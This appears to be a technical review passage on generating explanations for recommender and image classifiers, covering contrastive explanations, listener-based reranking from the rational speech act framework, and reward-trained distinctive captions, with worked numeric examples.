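The largest contributions to a score are often much the same for everybody. Take the invented film that viewer A would rate 4.32. A prompt that listed the contributions by size would put the Thrill Seeker second, with 0.44 stars, and the writing model would probably mention high energy. But A's own taste adds only 0.28 stars to the 4.04 that a viewer divided equally among the types would get. Each type's share of that difference is

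(A's weight − average weight) × (type's rating − film's average rating)

For the Epic Enthusiast, this is (0.6 − 0.2) × (4.6 − 4.04) = 0.224. The last column of the table compares the film with an invented one that A would rate 4.13. Each entry is A's weight for a type multiplied by the difference between that type's ratings of the two films.

| User type | Contribution to A's rating | Compared with the average viewer | Compared with the rival film |
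|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Enthusiast | 2.76 | +0.224 | +0.30 |
| Thought Provoker | 0.41 | −0.006 | −0.04 |
| Nostalgic Visionary | 0.39 | +0.014 | −0.01 |
| Thrill Seeker | 0.44 | −0.036 | 0 |
| Dark Explorer | 0.32 | +0.084 | −0.06 |
| **Total** | **4.32** | **+0.280** | **+0.19** |

The Thrill Seeker now counts slightly against the film, and it doesn't affect the comparison with the rival because thrill seekers rate both films 4.4. The second-largest reason the film suits A better than it suits the average viewer is that A has little in common with the Dark Explorer, who likes the film least. Comparing an item with a close rival also cancels out any feature that most recommended items share, whereas SHAP can still rank such a feature first.

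Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, take this kind of comparison from the recommender itself. To explain why it ranks item T above item C, their system looks for items in the user's history whose removal would reverse the order. A small network estimates, from 0 to 1, how much each item in the history supports T and how much it supports C. The item's score is then

support for T × (1 − support for C)

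An item that supports both T and C at 0.9 scores 0.09, while one that supports T at 0.7 and C at 0.1 scores 0.63. In an example with an artificial user, the recommender ranked *Alien* above *Braveheart*. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history reversed the order. *Apollo 13* and other space films had much lower scores, so "you like science fiction" would have explained the ranking poorly.

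Varasteh and colleagues check each answer by removing the items and running the recommender again. Across three datasets and two recommenders, their best version reversed the order for 77 to 92 percent of users. Training the network on comparisons raised the figure for matrix factorization on film ratings to 80 percent, from 65 percent when they combined scores from a network trained to explain single items.

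The answers are often hard to put into a sentence, though, because the successful removals averaged 7 to 24 items, depending on the dataset and recommender. The researchers suggest summarizing long lists, for example as "25 Marvel action films", but a summary can lose detail, just as the names of the film recommender's factors can. Many of the removals also relied on very popular items. It may be accurate to tell a user that her ranking would change if she had never liked *Star Wars* or *Titanic*, but it doesn't help her much. When the researchers barred the most popular 15 percent of items from the explanations, the share of users with a reversal on music data fell from over 80 percent to about 25 percent. They have not yet tested the explanations on users.

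### Contrasts that do not come from the recommender

A language model can also produce contrasts without any information from the recommender. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *The Blessing of Reasoning*, built LR-Recsys, a system that asks a language model for one reason why a customer would buy a product and one reason why she wouldn't. For a customer who had bought apples, oranges, pears and watermelon, GPT-4 explained a purchase of orange juice by her habit of buying fruit, and a decision not to buy it by a possible preference for whole fruit. Both reasons are plausible, and GPT-4 would have given both regardless of what the recommender predicted.

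LR-Recsys generates these texts before the recommender makes its prediction. It compresses each text into eight numbers, which the recommender uses as extra inputs. This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 5 to 14 percent compared with the best earlier systems, so the texts evidently contain useful information. But the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether either reason affected the prediction for a particular customer. A researcher could test this by replacing the numbers from that customer's texts with another customer's and checking whether the prediction changes.

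*Comparative Explanations of Recommendations* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes CompExp, a system that takes only the final scores from a recommender. It picks a sentence from an item's reviews that fits the gap between the item's score and the user's ratings of other items, then rewrites it. The explanations should therefore help a reader see which of two items the recommender ranks higher. To test this, the researchers showed people explanations of two beers and asked which they would choose. The answers agreed with the actual ranking 57 percent of the time for CompExp, and 56 and 53 percent for two systems that explain each item separately. Sentences from real reviews reached 72 percent. With 200 responses per system, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the experiment doesn't show that CompExp conveyed the ranking better than the other two systems.

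### Choosing a sentence that a listener can identify

Even well-chosen facts can lead to a generic sentence. One remedy is to generate several drafts and prefer those that would let a *listener* identify the case being described. The listener is a model that does the same job as the judge in a matching test. This idea comes from the *rational speech act* framework, which models a speaker who chooses words by considering how a listener would interpret them.

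Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, applied it to captions for photographs. Their listener needs no training of its own. If S(t | A) is the probability that the writing model produces text t for case A, and all the cases are equally likely, the listener's probability that t describes A is

L(A | t) = S(t | A) / Σ S(t | x)

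where the sum runs over all the cases x, including A. The text's score is then

S(t | A) × L(A | t)^α

A larger α gives more weight to the listener. Suppose there are two users, A and B, and a writing model that often gives both of them the same stock sentence. With α = 2, the scores for A are:

| Sentence | Writer's probability for A | Writer's probability for B | Listener's probability of A | Score |
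|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| Specific | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.857 | 0.220 |

Without the listener, the writing model would most often give A the stock sentence. With the listener, the specific sentence scores higher, although the margin is small and depends on α. With α = 1, the stock sentence would still score higher, at 0.35 to 0.26. Adding more users like B favors the specific sentence. With nine of them, the listener's probabilities would fall to 0.1 for the stock sentence and 0.4 for the specific one, and the specific sentence would score higher even with α = 1.

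For reranking to make explanations more grounded, the prompts for users A and B should differ only in the explained model's internal quantities. Otherwise the listener, like the judge in a matching test, could score text highly just because it repeats a title from A's viewing history. When only the quantities differ, a writing model that doesn't use them gives every sentence the same probability for both users. The listener then can't do better than chance on any sentence, and the ranking stays the same. Reranking can therefore strengthen a writing model's use of the quantities only if that model already uses them.

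The evidence that this works comes mostly from images. In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein (2016) had a model describe one of two cartoon scenes and asked people to pick the scene it described. In one pair, "the owl is wearing a hat" was true of the target but didn't help people identify it, whereas "the owl is sitting in the tree" did, because the other scene had no tree. People chose correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for an earlier system. In the researchers' tests, accuracy rose with the number of drafts, from 66 percent with one to 75 percent with ten and 83 percent with a hundred.

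Reranking can't select a sentence that the model never drafts. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues avoided this limit by applying the listener to each character as the model wrote it. In their test, an automatic listener used each caption to pick the right photograph from a group of ten similar ones. It succeeded for 68 percent of the captions on one set of photographs and 66 percent on another, up from 49 and 48 percent. In two-thirds of the cases where only the new caption succeeded, that caption was not among the ordinary model's 50 best candidates.

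The choice of listener also matters. Andreas and Klein warned that searching only for sentences that satisfy the listener could produce strings that no longer resemble human language, so their score, like the formula above, also counts how likely the writing model is to produce the sentence. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues trained a separate listener for their evaluation, since a model may interpret its own odd phrasing better than other readers would. Using a language model as both writer and listener can cause further problems. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) reports that models' skill at judging a text often didn't carry over to writing one, especially among open-weight models.

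### Rewarding text that identifies its class

Reranking adds work to every explanation. The alternative is to train the writing model to produce distinctive text. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) did this for a model that identified 200 bird species from photographs. They noted that "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" accurately describes a western grebe but could equally describe a Laysan albatross. Mentioning the grebe's red eye would distinguish the two.

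Their training minimised

L_text − λ R

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the words of human descriptions, and λ sets the weight of the reward R. The reward is the probability that a separate classifier gives to the correct species after reading only the generated sentence. The classifier never sees the photograph, so a sentence can earn a high reward only by containing enough information to identify the species. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded sentences more likely.

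Hendricks and colleagues trained four versions of the model, with and without this reward and with and without the species as an input to the writing model, to separate the two effects. They compared each generated sentence with human descriptions of all 200 species and recorded how highly the correct species ranked. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the explanations of 91 photographs, including those from a fifth model that was given only the species name. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

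| Version | Rank of the correct species, out of 200 | Bird watchers' ranking, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Photograph and species | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Photograph and reward | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Photograph, species and reward | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The reward made the text more specific to the species whether or not the model was told the species. But when the model wasn't told, the bird watchers ranked the rewarded text slightly below the plain descriptions. The ranking differences are small, so this is only weak evidence that more distinctive text isn't always a better explanation.

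The writing model could also earn the reward by describing the species instead of the bird in the photograph. When Hendricks and colleagues gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a very colourful species, its description included colours the bird didn't have. The same thing could happen with the correct label, because if most cardinals have a red beak, the phrase "red beak" helps the classifier even when the beak is hidden.

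Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, added a check to prevent this. Their system works as follows:

1. The writing model produces 100 candidate sentences for a photograph.
2. A program splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. A separate model looks for the part of the photograph that best matches each phrase.
4. A *phrase-critic* scores how well the whole sentence fits the photograph, and the system keeps the highest-scoring sentence that is also fluent.

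The phrase-critic learned from pairs of sentences, one true and one altered to include a small error, such as a black head in place of a red one. Sentences written for other photographs had made poor training material because they were often either obviously wrong or true by chance.

People then checked the explanations of 2,000 photographs. The phrase-critic raised the share of sentences with no errors from about 52 percent to 60 or 62 percent (the paper gives both figures), so more than a third still contained an error. The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.6 to 78.0 percent. The phrase-critic may therefore have favoured sentences with fewer phrases, or concentrated the errors in fewer sentences.

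Neither system shows how the classifier recognised the bird. Hendricks and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they wanted to justify a classification from visible evidence, not to describe the classifier's internal workings. A red eye may distinguish a bird's species even if the classifier relied on the shape of the bird's neck. The phrase-critic would still accept a mention of the red eye because it checks sentences against the photograph, not against the classifier.

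Researchers have since applied rewards to explanations of recommendations. Yang and colleagues rewarded CompExp for matching the words of the customer's own review, with more credit for rare words. A word's weight is

ln(number of sentences / number of sentences containing the word) + 1

so a word found in half of all sentences has a weight of 1.7, and one found in a thousandth of them has a weight of 7.9. The reward also penalises sentences that are short or lack rare words. Explanations of beers averaged 10.5 words with this reward, compared with 7.1 when every word counted equally. Sentences in real reviews averaged 11.1. But rare words can still be wrong. For a beer that the customer had described as clear yellow, CompExp wrote "hazy yellow" because it had started from another reviewer's sentence.

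*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes a more recent system, LLM2ER, which uses reinforcement learning with two models that score the quality of explanations. A quality score may not penalise text that would suit other users, as happened with the automatic judges of film explanations. Work on activations has used or proposed training objectives closer to the bird classifier's reward. Bauer and colleagues rewarded oracles for answers that changed with the context, with mixed results, and Denamganaï proposed adding a discriminative term to the training of natural language autoencoders.

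### When distinctive text misleads

The fact that best identifies a case may have hardly affected the output. In the film example, the Epic Enthusiast accounts for 80 percent of the 0.28-star difference between viewer A and the average viewer (0.224 stars), and the Nostalgic Visionary accounts for 5 percent. Suppose that 30 percent of viewers lean as strongly towards war epics as A does, but only 1 percent have as little in common with the Nostalgic Visionary. The preference for war epics then provides 1.7 bits of information about who A is, and the lack of nostalgia provides 6.6 bits. A writing model rewarded only for identifying A would mention the lack of nostalgia. A researcher can prevent this by removing minor factors before writing the prompt. A 20 percent threshold, for example, would keep only the Epic Enthusiast and the Dark Explorer.

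Invented details are harder to prevent. Suppose the writing model has a probability of 0.02 of telling A, falsely, that she loves silent films, and a probability of 0.0001 of telling B so. The listener then assigns a probability of 99.5 percent to the sentence describing A. At α = 5, the value Cohn-Gordon and colleagues used, the false sentence would score 0.020 and the stock sentence 0.022. At α = 6, the false sentence would score higher than the stock sentence. The specific sentence from the earlier example would score 0.139 at α = 5, higher than both, so the risk is greatest when the writing model has nothing specific and true to say.

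In theory, the listener could prevent this. The literal listener in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) rules out every case in which the statement is false, and counts "this happened because of X" as true only where X was a cause, so a false explanation would point to the wrong case. A listener calculated from the writing model's probabilities has no such rule, because it measures only which texts the model tends to write for which cases.

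A system therefore needs to check drafts for truth before it ranks them. It can discard drafts that fail a claim-by-claim check like the one researchers have used on SHAP tables, but that check would not cover claims about a language model's plans.

Sometimes nothing true and relevant distinguishes a case from others. Varasteh and colleagues give the example of a recommender that ranks *Barbie* above *A Taste of Cherry*, an acclaimed Iranian film with a small audience. No realistic change to a user's history may reverse this order, and they suggest that the system should then give a general explanation instead of a personalized one. A model trained to write distinctive explanations would lose reward for this accurate answer, so the training has to make an exception for cases that the explained model treats alike.
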